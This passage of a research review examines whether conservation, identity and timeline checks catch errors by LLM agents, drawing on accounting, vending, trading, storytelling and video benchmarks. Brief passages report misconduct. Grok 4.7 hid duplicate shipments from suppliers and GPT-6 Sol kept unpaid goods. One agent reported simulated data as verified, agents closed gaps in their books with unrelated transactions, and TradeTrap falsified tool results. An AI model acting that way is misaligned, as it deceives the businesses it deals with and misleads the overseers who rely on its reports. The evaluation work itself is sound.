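| Wrote the plan with no extra help | 1.75 | 1.11 |
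| Saw the result of every action | 0.06 | 1.98 |
| Predicted how each action would change the state | 0.69 | 1.13 |
| Looked for hazards before each action | 1.57 | 0.55 |
| Predicted changes and looked for hazards | 0.47 | 0.34 |

Feedback almost eliminated impossible actions, so the failure rates for plans made without feedback don't apply to agents that can see the results of their actions. But latent failures, which the simulator didn't warn about, increased. Lu and colleagues attribute the increase to the extra actions GPT-5.4 took when it changed its plans. Predicting how the state would change didn't reduce latent failures either. Combining those predictions with a search for hazards raised the share of error-free plans from 13% to 54%.

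### Where a failed run goes wrong

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Most of the tasks were research questions, and the rest involved programming. For each run, the researchers looked for the earliest mistake that led to the failure.

In the 88 runs on research questions, that mistake came a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the visible symptom followed a median of 67% of the run later. In a run of 100 steps, that would mean a mistake around step 18 and a symptom around step 85. The gap is long partly because Wang and colleagues dated the symptom to the final wrong answer or the end of the run. But the early start matters for testing, since a check that runs only at the end can't prevent the work built on the mistake. Wang and colleagues also cite *Failure as a Process* by Zhao, Li and colleagues,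 which found early errors and late symptoms in 1,794 runs of coding agents.

In 42% of the failed runs, the first mistake was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it had never done. In 11%, an agent misread or ignored information it had received. The remaining failures began with problems such as garbled handovers between agents and faulty tools.

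Invariants can't catch most wrong decisions, because an agent can know exactly how much stock it has and still set a bad price. Made-up facts are easier to catch if they conflict with a record. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the log contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. In 19 others, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. For example, one agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

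An agent or tool detected a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the mistake. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the problem returned in another form.

Wang and colleagues point out that ordinary integrity checks can show that a stored item is intact, but an intact item can still be wrong. Suppose an agent misreads a supplier's price of $2.10 as $1.20 and saves it in its notes. If the figure stays unchanged, a continuity check will pass at every step, and only a comparison with the supplier's message or an invoice will expose the mistake. This may explain why misread information took a median of 8.5 steps to produce a symptom, compared with 5 for made-up facts.

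An agent made an identity error in a separate run in a simulated software company. It had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of finding Alex's, sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. An identity check on account numbers could have caught this, because the message went to an account that wasn't Alex's, but a check on names might have missed it.

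The language model Claude classified the runs behind these figures, and no humans independently repeated the work. In 59% of the 88 research runs, the step Claude marked as the first mistake was within one step of an existing human label, although the human labels marked the decisive mistake, which isn't always the first. The sample contains no successful runs, so it can't show how often mistakes lead to failure. In 92 of the runs, the agents changed nothing outside their own workspace, so the sample provides little evidence about errors with money or stock.

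### A year with a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts an agent in charge of a whole simulated business, which makes it closer to the shop in the earlier examples than AccountingBench, a benchmark that concentrates on bookkeeping. The agent orders stock, sets prices and pays daily fees for a vending machine. Each decision is simple, but a run can use more than 20 million tokens.

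Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into long "meltdown" loops about something irrelevant, from which they rarely recovered. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these failures and when the agent's context window (the amount of text it can work with at once) filled up, so running out of room doesn't seem to be the main cause.

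Checks could catch some of these mistakes. If an agent pays for 100 drinks and forgets the order, a conservation check fails because its records show the money spent but no drinks in stock or in transit. If the agent believes a delivery arrived two days after it was ordered, when delivery takes at least five days, a timeline check fails. These checks could miss a meltdown loop, because the agent's records can all be correct during one.

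According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The agent starts with $500 and is scored on its bank balance after a simulated year. Andon Labs, the benchmark's developer, estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reported average balances of $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra, $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Small differences between these averages mean little because each comes from only five or six runs. The leaderboard on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* page gives a margin of about $2,100 either way for Claude Opus 5.

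The balances don't measure how well the agents kept track, because they also depend on pricing and negotiation. Some agents also gained from other parties' errors. Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and that Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments from the suppliers who sent them. A check that compared deliveries with payments would find the extra goods, but Grok 4.7 evidently knew about the duplicates, so in its case the mismatch would be a sign of dishonesty rather than a tracking error.

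### Matching errors to checks

The table sorts the errors by the checks that could catch them if the tester has the opening state, the agent's notes and plans, and a complete and accurate log of tool results. None of the three checks can catch the errors in the last five rows.

| Error | Conservation check | Identity check | Timeline check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A total leaves out a purchase or a loss | Yes | No | No |
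| A fact changes although no event affected it | Yes, if the tester checks that fact separately | Only if an object moves, disappears or appears twice | No |
| The cook pours from an empty jug | Yes, if amounts can't be negative | No | Yes, if a rule puts filling before pouring |
| The cook picks up an egg while holding a bowl | Yes, with a limit of one object in the hand | No | Yes, if a rule puts setting the bowl down first |
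| The cook takes an object from a place it has left | Only if that place has no others of its kind | Yes | No |
| The agent confuses two parcels or two people | No | Yes, if each has its own label or number | No |
| The agent forgets an order | Yes, if the tester counts goods in transit | Yes, if each order has a number | Only once the delivery is overdue |
| The agent misreads a delivery date | No | No | Yes, if the date it believes is impossible |
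| Raw chicken contaminates a salad | No | No | No |
| The agent repeats itself or waits forever | No | No | No |
| The agent makes a bad decision with the right facts | No | No | No |
| The agent pursues the wrong goal | No | No | No |
| The agent believes a plausible falsehood that no record contradicts | No | No | No |

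## Do sums and balances catch an agent's bookkeeping errors?

Bookkeeping errors should be among the easiest to check, because double-entry records have followed a conservation law for centuries, that total debits must equal total credits. Several 2026 studies show which of a language model's accounting errors this rule can expose.

### Every entry twice

Double-entry bookkeeping records each transaction in at least two accounts, with equal debits and credits. A debit increases an asset (such as cash or stock) or an expense. A credit reduces an asset, or increases income, the owner's equity or a liability, which is money owed. If every can costs $1, the canned-drink shop makes these entries:

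| Event | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Buys 24 cans for $24 | Stock $24 | Cash $24 |
| Sells 12 cans at $2 | Cash $24 | Sales $24 |
| The 12 cans leave the stock | Cost of sales $12 | Stock $12 |

*TokenBank* (2026), a design for financial infrastructure for AI services, expresses the rule for an ordinary transfer as

sum of credits − sum of debits = 0

Every entry adds up to zero, so the sum over all accounts never changes. Unlike the check on total cans, this check needs no separate record of what came in and went out, because each entry shows both where the value came from and where it went.

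Grouping the accounts gives the equation behind every balance sheet:

assets = liabilities + equity

The shop opens with $200 in cash and $40 worth of cans, and it owes nothing, so its equity is $240. It closes with $200 in cash and $52 worth of cans. The $12 profit raises equity to $252, which matches the assets.

The rule exposes an entry that has only one side, or one with $24 on one side and $42 on the other. It misses any error that changes both sides equally, since such an error again satisfies w·e = 0. A bookkeeper can leave out a transaction, enter it twice, enter the same wrong amount on both sides or choose the wrong account, and the books will still balance. Accounting software also typically rejects unbalanced entries, so an agent's books may already balance before anyone checks them.

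### Balance sheets that don't match their own entries

A tester can learn more by comparing a balance sheet with the entries behind it. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six language models could prepare a business's accounts from its paperwork. Each of the 710 test records is a set of documents from an invented business, such as invoices, bank statements and contracts, some of them irrelevant. The model also gets the opening balances and a list of permitted accounts. It has to write the journal entries (the debits and credits for each transaction), cite the supporting documents and produce the closing balance sheet.

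In 230 of the records, the documents contradict one another, and the model should name the contradiction and produce no accounts. For the other 480, the researchers scored each model's work in two ways. They compared the model's reported balance sheet with the correct one. They also replayed the model's entries from the opening balances and checked whether that gave the correct balance sheet.

| Model | Reported balance sheet correct | Balance sheet replayed from entries correct | Entries written, as a share of those expected |
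|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | 91% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | 94% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | 53% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | 94% |

DeepSeek Chat's entries led to the right balance sheet in 47.3% of the records, but it reported the right one in only 6.7%. So in at least 40.6% of the records, its entries led to the right balance sheet, but it added them up incorrectly.

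Both scores in the table depend on ground-truth labels, because each compares a balance sheet with the correct one. But a tester can compare the reported balance sheet with the replayed one without knowing the correct figures. This takes only the opening balances, the model's own entries and some addition. If the two differ, the model has made a mistake in at least one of them. (The same method works for any total that software can recompute from an agent's tool results.)

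The published scores give a minimum for how many records this label-free check would have flagged. The replayed and reported sheets must differ whenever the replayed one is right and the reported one is wrong, so the check would have flagged at least 195 of DeepSeek Chat's 480 records, and at least 26% to 31% of the records for Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 235B and Claude Haiku 4.5. The actual numbers may be higher, since the two sheets can also differ when both are wrong.

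The check would have been much less useful for GPT-5. More than half of its balance sheets were wrong, but its two scores were almost equal. Those scores are averages, so the two sheets may still have disagreed on individual records, though Tumpati and colleagues describe GPT-5 as comparatively self-consistent. Comparing the entries with the balance sheet can't reveal an error that is in both.

Grok-4.3's books were fairly consistent for a worse reason. It wrote only 40% as many entries as the correct accounts contained, and any transaction missing from the entries is also missing from the replay. To find such omissions, a tester has to check the entries against the documents, for example by looking for a payment on the bank statement that has no matching entry.

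The models may have added badly because they had little chance to work through the sums. Of the six models, all available by mid-2026, GPT-5 ran on a low reasoning setting and the other five ran without reasoning. In tests by Hou and colleagues, writing out the steps made running totals much more accurate. An agent that reasons at length or uses a calculator may have a much smaller gap.

Sums and balances can't catch a wrong citation, because a citation has no amount and the books balance whichever document the model cites. On a smaller set of records, 52% of Gemini 3 Flash's entries with the right accounts and amount cited the wrong documents. An auditor who follows such a citation will find the wrong evidence. Stronger instructions about citations reduced this error by only 1.4 percentage points, while removing the irrelevant documents reduced it by 26.4 points.

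### Showing a model its own discrepancies

Tumpati and colleagues then tested whether models could use the comparison to correct themselves. They tested Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 235B and Claude Haiku 4.5, which all had large gaps, on 143 records, 120 consistent and 23 contradictory. After each model answered, software replayed its entries and listed any differences from its balance sheet. For example, a message might show that the model had put current assets at $48,500 while its entries implied $51,300. The message didn't contain the correct figures or identify any faulty entry. The model then had one chance to revise its answer.

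The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points for all three models. Gemini 3 Flash gained 32.5 points, or 39 more correct balance sheets among the 120 consistent records. In 45 records where its entries were right but its balance sheet was wrong, one revision corrected 38 balance sheets, while choosing the best of three fresh drafts corrected 13.

The message includes the replayed figures, so a model can achieve much of this gain by copying them. A business could achieve the same gain more simply by having software calculate the balance sheet from the entries. The two would then always agree, so comparing them would no longer reveal anything.

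The feedback also reduced how often the models named contradictions correctly. The rate fell by 13 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash (3 of the 23 contradictory records), 17 for Qwen 3 235B (4 records) and 52 for Claude Haiku 4.5 (12 records). Gemini 3 Flash's drop could easily be chance.

Balancing the books is the wrong goal when the source documents contradict each other. In one bundle of documents, a business charges a customer no sales tax because of an exemption certificate, but the certificate has expired and another document gives California's rate as 8.25%. The model should report this conflict, but arithmetic won't reveal it because entries without the tax still balance.

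Tumpati and colleagues explain the loss by the content of the feedback. If a model's first answer misses the contradiction, the message lists differences in the balance sheet, which encourages the model to make the figures agree instead of reconsidering the documents. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model that missed the contradiction at first would have scored nothing without feedback either. For the rate to fall, the models must have failed on some contradictions that they named correctly in the ordinary test. They may have withdrawn a correct warning when they saw a difference to resolve. (Agents have also closed gaps in their books with unrelated transactions, which is a more serious form of the same problem.)

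Simple sums could have helped with some of the contradictions. On the main set, the six models together correctly named 98% of the bank statements whose closing balance didn't fit the listed payments, but only 60% of the invoices whose figures didn't add up to the stated total. Once it had extracted the figures, a program could find both kinds by addition. The models correctly named only 23% of the tax refund claims that the documents didn't support, and a program would need tax rules to find those.

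### The right amount in the wrong account

More recent models with better tools make a different mix of errors. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem, 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on writing the journal entry for each of 118 cryptocurrency transactions from the ledgers of seven real organisations. The models ran at their highest reasoning settings and could run commands on a computer. Each model tried each task three times, making 4,248 attempts in all.

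The models posted to a wrong account in 2,328 attempts but wrote a wrong amount in only 198. In 2,141 of those 2,328 attempts, the model wrote the right number of lines but put at least one in the wrong account. Khattab and colleagues also looked at each model's best attempt at each task. The amounts matched the organisation's entry 97.8% of the time, but the account that mattered most was right only 56.3% of the time.

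Suppose a company receives $5,000 in digital dollars from a sister company that it must repay, and the model mistakes the payment for a customer's fee. A balance check can't catch this error.

| | Correct entry | Model's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Debit | Company wallet $5,000 | Company wallet $5,000 |
| Credit | Owed to sister company $5,000 | Consulting income $5,000 |
| Debits minus credits | $0 | $0 |
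| Change in assets | +$5,000 | +$5,000 |
| Change in liabilities | +$5,000 | $0 |
| Change in equity | $0 | +$5,000 |

Both entries balance, and assets equal liabilities plus equity after either one. But the model's entry omits a $5,000 debt and overstates profit by the same amount. Replaying the entries reproduces the error. The blockchain's public record is also consistent with the model's entry, because the wallet did receive $5,000.

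The sister company's books could expose the error. Debts between companies in a group should cancel out across the group, so if the sister company has recorded a $5,000 loan, the group's accounts will be off by $5,000. This is still a conservation check, but it uses a record from outside the company.

Khattab and colleagues also showed that entries can pass a balance check even when the amounts are wrong. They took correct entries and replaced every amount with 999.99. Debits still equalled credits, and the altered entries passed six of the seven required tests, failing only the one that depended on the known answer.

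The model gets few amounts wrong partly because the task gives it the value of each transaction. Choosing an account is harder because the median task lists 569 of them. Some of the accounts marked wrong may also be defensible, since the answer key is what the organisation recorded.

Across the 480 consistent records, Tumpati and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash made 85 account errors, compared with 202 arithmetic errors and 1,033 missing entries. But their scoring program counted an account error only if the entry cited the right documents. An entry with both the wrong account and the wrong documents counted as one missing entry and one extra entry, so 85 is probably too low.

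Longer accounting jobs remained difficult for models from mid-2026. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) set 160 tasks that involved reconciling accounts, posting transactions and producing reports. The most reliable model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 2.6% of the tasks in all eight attempts. Muse Spark 1.1 completed the most tasks at least once in eight attempts, at 21.5%. These scores cover whole tasks, so they don't show how many of the failures a balance check would have caught.

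### When a source document is wrong

Accounting equations can also test the documents an agent relies on. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, built environments for training agents, one of which concerns an invented company called Juniper Ridge Holdings. They generated a correct set of accounts, then introduced errors into some of the company's filings. The agent has to reconstruct the correct accounts. These are the 2025 figures in millions of dollars:

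| | Correct accounts | Original annual report |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 246 | 239 |
| Owed by customers | 147 | 138 |
| Stock | 62 | 62 |
| Other assets | 732 | 726 |
| Sum of these four lines | 1,187 | 1,165 |
| Stated total assets | 1,187 | 1,187 |
| Liabilities plus equity | 1,187 | 1,187 |

The annual report satisfies the main equation because the errors are in the individual assets, not in the total. Adding up the individual assets reveals a shortfall of 22.

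The cash figure fails another check. The company began the year with 256 in cash, took in 365 from its operations, and spent 110 on investments and 265 on financing, such as repaying loans. It should have ended with

256 + 365 − 110 − 265 = 246

The report gives 239. A later amendment changes this to 243, which is also wrong.

If the cash movements are right, this equation also gives the correct cash figure. Correcting cash accounts for 7 of the missing 22. The other 15 must come from the remaining three assets, but the sum can't show which. A separate data file in the same packet lists 147 for money owed by customers and 732 for other assets, and with those figures the assets add up to 1,187. Under the task's written rules, the agent should prefer that file, and the sums support the choice.

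These checks would have missed the corruption if the report had also lowered total assets and equity by 22 and cash from operations by 7, because the sums would then all have agreed. Hu and colleagues built the exercise as training material, so it shows which errors the checks can catch, but not how often agents catch them.

### Comparing a trading agent's book with the broker's

Every day, a trading firm compares its own record of cash and shares with its broker's. The broker keeps its record independently, so the comparison can find errors that leave the firm's record balanced.

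*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a November survey of trading agents, gives an invented example of an agent that owns 2,000 Nvidia shares and orders 1,000 more, but the broker can buy only 800. The agent's book shows 3,000 shares and the broker's shows 2,800. Suppose the shares cost $100 each. The agent debits its shares and credits its cash by $100,000, so its book balances even though the broker's statement shows 200 fewer shares and $20,000 more cash.

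Ren and colleagues found no study that had introduced errors into a trading agent's book and then reconciled it with broker or blockchain records. *TradeTrap* (2025), the closest work on the effects of such errors, describes two ways of corrupting an agent's view of its portfolio. One adds false transactions to the file where the agent looks up its holdings. The other falsifies the balances and completed trades that the agent's tools report after each action. According to Ren and colleagues, such tampering led to a 61% loss in one test, and the usual risk controls did not respond.

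A replay would reproduce falsified tool results, so the tester would need a statement directly from the broker.

Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *FIDES-Live*, came close to the missing test. They examined 7,299 rounds of simulated cryptocurrency trading and 310 of simulated share trading by ten models. In each round, they checked whether

closing cash = opening cash − purchases + sales − fees

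A similar check covered the quantity of each asset, and every round passed both checks. But software kept these accounts, so the result shows that the software worked, not that the models tracked their holdings correctly. The same applies to *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026), in which the total money in a simulated town matched the sum of all balances at each of 41,328 recorded moments.

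Tian and colleagues checked the models' own reports against the accounts. Eight of the ten models reported the cryptocurrency accounts correctly at least 99.7% of the time, but DeepSeek V3.2 did so in only 90 of 628 rounds. Many failed reports across the models were unreadable files rather than wrong figures. In one readable report, DeepSeek V3.2 gave the right cash, total value and holdings, and wrote that no orders had gone through, but entered the number of completed orders as two. Balance checks would have missed that mistake. The test measured copying more than tracking, because each model was shown the correct account just before it wrote its report.

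The researchers tested their checking program on altered balances and it handled them correctly, but they did not introduce errors into a model's account during trading. They also simulated the trades on their own computers, so no outside broker held a second record.

*Inside the Trading Loop* (2026) compares a reconstruction of an agent's trading with the account's own records. The reconstruction reproduced 77% of the completed trades over 83 trading dates, yet its daily returns had a correlation of 0.985 with the account's over a slightly longer period. Similar returns can therefore hide many differences in individual trades. Work on the reconstruction also uncovered a fault that could have made the same order go through twice. However, the study deliberately changed only market sentiment scores, not the agent's book.

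Such errors also occur without being planted. *AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes an agent that traded through a practice account with a real broker. The broker's system returned a reply that looked successful but contained no order number, and the agent's software recorded the order as submitted. This used up five single-use trading rules on trades that never existed. No automatic check detected the problem, and the operator found it by reading the agent's journal. Matching each order in the journal with an order number at the broker would have revealed it.

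An outside record helps only if someone checks it again after things change. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026) describes an agent that concluded a user had no account on the trading platform Hyperliquid, then kept saying so after the cause of the problem was gone.

Some companies already reconcile agents' positions automatically. *The Agentic ETF* (2026) describes Scalar Field, a platform that compares the combined positions of all its trading strategies with the broker's holdings. If a strategy's holdings fall too low, the platform freezes it and refuses new orders until the records agree.

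No study published since the survey appears to have measured how well such reconciliation catches planted errors. Ren and colleagues propose introducing known faults, then counting how many affected decisions a reviewer finds and how many unaffected ones the reviewer wrongly flags.

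## Do checks on identity and time catch contradictions?

A broker's statement lists cash and shares as numbers, so a program can compare it with an agent's book line by line. But agents describe most people, objects and events in ordinary sentences, and some AI systems produce video. To check identity or time in these, a tester first has to convert the text or video into entries that a program can compare. Mistakes in the conversion can hide a real contradiction or create a false one.

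### Turning sentences into a ledger

Suppose an agent that manages a bicycle repair shop writes three notes in one day:

- 9:00: "Maya's bike is in the workshop."
- 11:30: "The red bike has gone to Sam for new brakes."
- 14:00: "Maya's bike is on its stand in the workshop."

To check them, the tester builds a fact ledger, a running list of what is true and since when. A program, usually a language model, extracts the claims from each note, such as "Maya's bike: in the workshop", and decides which mentions refer to the same thing, for example whether the red bike is Maya's. It then stores each claim with the time it became true and compares every new claim with those already in the ledger.

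Each entry has a thing x, a property a, a value v and a period T. Two entries contradict each other if

x = x′, a = a′, T overlaps T′, and v and v′ cannot both be true

Checking the last condition takes some knowledge of the world. "On its stand" and "in the workshop" can both be true, and so can "with Sam" and "in the workshop" if Sam works there.

The periods are also hard to fill in, because people rarely write down when a fact stops being true. The usual solution is to assume that a fact holds until a later event changes it, as a continuity check does. Under that assumption, if the red bike is Maya's and Sam works across town, the bike is at Sam's from 11:30 onward, so the note at 14:00 fails the check. The agent may have lost track of the bike, or Sam may have returned it without anyone recording it.

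| Step | Possible mistake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the claims | Reads "Sam may take the red bike" as "Sam has the red bike" | False alarm |
| Match the mentions | Takes the red bike for another customer's | Missed contradiction |
| Match the mentions | Takes two red bikes for one | False alarm |
| Store the times | Dates a note about yesterday to today | Either |
| Compare the values | Treats the stand and the workshop as different places | False alarm |

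To find a contradiction, the program has to extract the first claim correctly, extract the second correctly, and match both to the same thing. If each of these three steps independently succeeds 95% of the time, the program can compare only about 86% of contradictory pairs. A wrong entry can also cause false alarms about correct claims until someone removes it.

Numbered tags on the bikes would make the matching easy. When names and times are reliable, a program can check the entries for impossible durations, using the same difference constraints as for deliveries, or for impossible sequences of events, as in checks of database histories.

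### Stories in which people move without moving

In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a fact ledger to test models that narrate interactive stories. They made 100 stories from film synopses. In each one, the model under test narrates while a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays a character and tries to disrupt the plot, for example by accusing a suspect before there is any evidence. A run ends at the first contradiction, when the narrator has achieved all the story's goals, or after 100 turns.

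The ledgers start with an average of about 17 facts. After every reply, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the facts the reply adds and those it makes untrue. It also looks for conflicts with the current facts, player actions that the narrator ignored, and breaches of the plot's rules. Another call reviews any conflict before the run stops. If there is no conflict, the program updates the ledger, keeping outdated facts in the record but leaving them out of later checks.

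The instructions guard against some common extraction mistakes. A character's statement does not automatically count as a fact, and an action under way does not count as finished. When in doubt, the auditor leaves the ledger unchanged.

In a story based on *Alien*, the ledger placed Dallas on the ship's bridge. The narrator then described him standing in a doorway, not on the bridge, without saying how he had moved. In an *Indiana Jones* story, a fully inflated raft was suddenly flat. In one based on *Casino Royale*, the player pointed at two suspects and the narrator replied that both had vanished.

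| Narrator | Average turns | Runs with a fact conflict | Runs that broke a plot rule | Runs that ignored the player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8 | 64% | 32% | 11% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.8 | 68% | 33% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 55% | 32% | 23% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 7.9 | 65% | 47% | 12% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.9 | 66% | 54% | 11% |

One reply can contain several kinds of conflict, so some rows add up to more than 100%. GPT-5.2 did best, but only 42% of its stories were free of conflicts after 20 turns. That is equivalent to about 4% of the remaining conflict-free stories developing a conflict on each turn. All six models predate the strongest ones of late 2026.

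Each narrator had the current facts in its prompt, so simple forgetting can't explain these failures. The prompt also made reaching the next plot point the top priority, which may have encouraged sudden jumps. With the hostile player, GPT-4o-mini's stories lasted 22 turns on average, and 60% ended with a fact conflict. With a cooperative player, they lasted 46 turns and 56% still ended that way, but the rate of fact conflicts per reply was less than half as high.

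HiAgent, a memory system that summarises earlier events for the model, cut the share of runs in which GPT-4o-mini broke plot rules from 26% to 4%. It made almost no difference to fact conflicts, and the share of runs in which the model ignored the player rose from 13% to 38%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the summaries lost the details of what the player had done.

A human author narrated the *Iron Man* story against the same kind of hostile player, handled all 19 of the player's moves and reached the end without a conflict. Five of the six models failed on that story within four turns.

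This benchmark's labels come from an auditor, a model that decides what counts as a conflict, though nobody had to write correct replies. The choice of auditor matters more for some rules than for others. Depending on which of three auditors judged it, GPT-4o-mini's rate of fact conflicts was 60%, 64% or 67%, while its rate of broken plot rules ranged from 26% to 41%.

The plot rules also partly check whether a story follows the expected plot. In the *Iron Man* story, Tony Stark's captors must force him to work in their workshop before he can secretly build his armour. A story in which he built it at home would break that rule, even though its events would be possible. By contrast, the rule that Dallas can't be in two places at once applies to any plot.

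### What could she have known?

Some contradictions concern what a person knew rather than where something was. In a story based on *Halloween*, the narrator had Laurie call out to Michael by name before she could have been aware of him. An agent working in an office can make the same mistake if it searches a company's records and assumes that everyone had always known everything it finds.

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) tests for this with questions such as whether Morgan could have known on March 5, using only what was available to her then, that a customer called Acme was likely to leave. If the first report of the risk is dated March 12, the answer is no. An agent that finds the report and answers yes has used information that was not available to Morgan on March 5.

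The rule has two parts. A document counts as available to a person at time t if

date of the document ≤ t, and the person's role gives access to the system that holds it

A program can apply this rule to every document in the agent's log. It needs the dates, the access rules and a complete log, but not the right answer to the question, so this part of GroundEval is label-free. Scoring the agent's answer does require a label, because the program compares the answer with one derived from the event log of a simulated company.

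That company has 72 people, nine record systems and 22,530 events over 60 days. Flynt gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro 30 questions about what people could have known. Its answers averaged 0.214 out of 1 with access to the records and 0.200 without, so searching the records barely helped. The violation rate on these questions was 12.4%, which Flynt attributes to crossing the limits of people's roles.

In one case, the agent had to decide whether Patty, who worked in human resources, could have known about a design discussion between two colleagues. The agent saw that Patty had attended a meeting with both of them and concluded that she had access to meeting transcripts. It then opened several transcripts that her role didn't allow her to read. The program recorded seven violations and marked the answer wrong.

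The agent's inference was poor, but the rule is also too simple to describe what people know. Someone without permission to open a meeting's transcript may still know what was said because they attended or a colleague told them. A check based only on file access would raise a false alarm in those cases. It would also miss information that reached the agent outside the logged tools, such as a fact a programmer put in its prompt.

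GroundEval also tests claims that something never happened. One question was whether a page about a colleague named Jamie had been created on March 2. The agent answered no, but the page did exist and the agent had never opened it. Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, which saw only the question and the reply, rated the answer 0.90 and 0.85 out of 1. A ledger built from the agent's own notes would not have revealed the error either, because the page wasn't in them. A tester who doesn't know the answer can catch the error by listing the places where the page should be and checking whether the agent looked there.

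### Claims about a customer's journey

A shopping assistant may tell a customer that an order is complete when the customer has only looked at a pair of shoes. *User-State Verification in Conversational Commerce* (Carvalho, Krivic and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to catch such claims. The researchers work at Rezolve AI, which sells AI to online shops, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

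Their program replays the shop's log of clicks and purchases to work out what is in the cart, whether checkout has started and whether the order is complete. Alongside its message to the customer, the assistant lists its claims about these facts in a fixed format, which avoids having to extract them from prose. Four rules then compare the listed claims with the replayed state. The rules check only the list, so they would miss an error that appeared only in the message.

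The test used 90 real sessions from a fashion shop and a luxury reseller. The models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-32B, which are all well behind the current frontier. These are the ranges across the four models for claims about whether the cart was empty and whether checkout had started:

| What the model had to work with | Questions answered | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of the session | 62–99% | 86–97% |
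| The summary and permission to say "unknown" | 15–27% | 92–99% |
| The summary and the replayed state | 84–99% | 99.5–100% |

When the models had only the summary, 2.4% to 8.5% of their answers claimed progress that the log didn't support. The near-perfect scores in the last row mostly show that the models could copy the answers, because the replayed state contains them.

The rule for the cart's contents also misses some errors. It requires only that every item the assistant mentions is in the cart and that the quantity is no higher than in the log. An assistant that mentioned one shirt when the cart held three, or left out the shirts altogether, would pass.

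A small user study suggests that customers can't be relied on to catch errors that a check against the log would find. Carvalho and colleagues showed 42 people, recruited from the company and personal contacts, either an unchecked reply or a corrected one. In one scenario, the unchecked reply wrongly stated that checkout had started. Of the people who saw it, 71% judged it factually correct, while only 29% of the other group judged the corrected reply correct. The researchers attribute this to the mistake appearing in an otherwise accurate summary. People noticed more obvious errors, and nobody accepted a reply that described a cart with three items as empty.

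A timeline rule that customers must put something in the cart before they buy it would have flagged about a third of the fashion shop's sessions. All 37 sessions reached an order, but only about 25 reached the cart stage in the log. There may have been nothing wrong with the other orders, since those customers may have bought with a single click or filled their carts before the log began.

### Objects that vanish or multiply on video

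Video world models predict what will happen in a scene by generating a video of it, which can help a robot choose its next action. They make visible identity errors, and counting the objects can reveal some of these errors.

*Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 video models on 300 animated scenes. The models saw the first half of each scene and had to produce the second. In one scene, three coloured balls rolled into a tunnel, and Gemini Omni Flash ended its video with four. A tester can reject that video without knowing how the scene should look, because passing through a tunnel can't create a ball. A video that ended with two balls outside might be correct, though, if the third was still in the tunnel.

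Another scene had three identical cups on a turntable, with a ball under the front one. After half a turn, the cup with the ball was at the back, but Seedance 2.5 lifted the cup now at the front. A count would have missed this mistake, just as it would have missed the swapped parcels in the lockers.

The study doesn't report how often objects vanished or multiplied. Its main measure is a ranking by human raters, who chose the better of two videos on several criteria at once. Zhang and colleagues rejected language models as judges because earlier research had found that these models reason poorly about the same physical principles.

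Yang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *RoboProbe*, measured persistence more directly in videos of robots handling objects. Their program follows the object that the robot is supposed to move and looks for three events: a second copy of the object, a new one that appears while the original is still visible, and an object that disappears in the middle of the picture. Separately, the model Gemini looks at 16 frames and estimates the probability that any object has appeared from nowhere or been duplicated. The final score is

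V = ½ [rank(Gemini's estimate) + rank(strongest of the three events)]

Each rank is a percentile among all the videos in the test, so a video's score depends on the rest of the batch. The program can't detect a fault in a single video without others to compare it with. Yang and colleagues turned scores into alarms by choosing the cut-off that best matched human labels on the same videos.

| Source of the videos | Faulty according to people | Flagged by RoboProbe | Flagged by Gemini alone |
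|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3 Nano | 12.6% | 17.7% | 15.9% |
| ABot-PhysWorld | 13.8% | 16.9% | 16.2% |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 15.9% | 22.9% | 21.2% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 30.4% | 38.5% | 40.8% |
| Wan2.2 5B | 56.2% | 55.8% | 63.8% |
| Real recordings | 0% (assumed) | 12.3% | 0.8% |

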